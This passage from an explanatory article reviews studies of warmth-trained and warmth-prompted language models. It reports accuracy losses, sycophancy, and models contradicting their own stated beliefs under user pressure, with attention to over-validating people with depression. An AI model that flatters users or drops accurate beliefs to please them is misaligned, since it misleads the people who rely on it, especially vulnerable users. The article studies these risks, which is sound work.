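Averaged over the nine comparisons, the warm versions lost slightly less accuracy than the ones trained on the original replies. Most of the loss therefore came from training on these conversations rather than from the warmth, perhaps because casual multi-turn chat is so unlike exam questions. But with ten times as much training data, the loss from the data could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. The cold replies may also have improved accuracy by giving the model practice in being brief and direct.

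Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth does make a model less reliable when the model applies it to everything. They told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in all its answers, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Training data can't explain that drop, because they didn't retrain the model. It scored highest when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. The always-warm instruction had mixed effects on a small Llama model, improving its mathematics but halving its accuracy in medical reasoning. They also trained models on a smaller set of examples chosen to match the tests. For all three models, the uniformly warm versions were more likely than versions with a varied tone to contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure.

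Neither study directly tests over-validation in mental health. Unlike the question of whether the Earth is flat, a belief such as "my colleagues want me gone" may have no right answer, and a chatbot can't look it up. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too much when giving personal advice. The sadness result is the most relevant to people with depression, who often express a low mood and a harsh belief about themselves in the same sentence. Shi's team also added emotional sentences to questions. Their models' honesty and resistance to flattery improved, but medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases. A small Llama model sometimes answered an upset user's medical question by recommending crisis support.

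It isn't known whether the leading models of late 2026 would respond to warmth training in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024, and Shi's team worked mainly with small ones. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters of varying agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, and in one they were less so. Newer models make fewer related mistakes in the Transluce tests and the benchmark by Ariel and Laban, but those tests compare finished products, which differ in far more than warmth. Developers now know to look for sycophancy, because OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over it in 2025. But a small company that retrains an open model to be a caring companion may not run the same checks, and standard tests of knowledge and safety would probably not reveal the problem.
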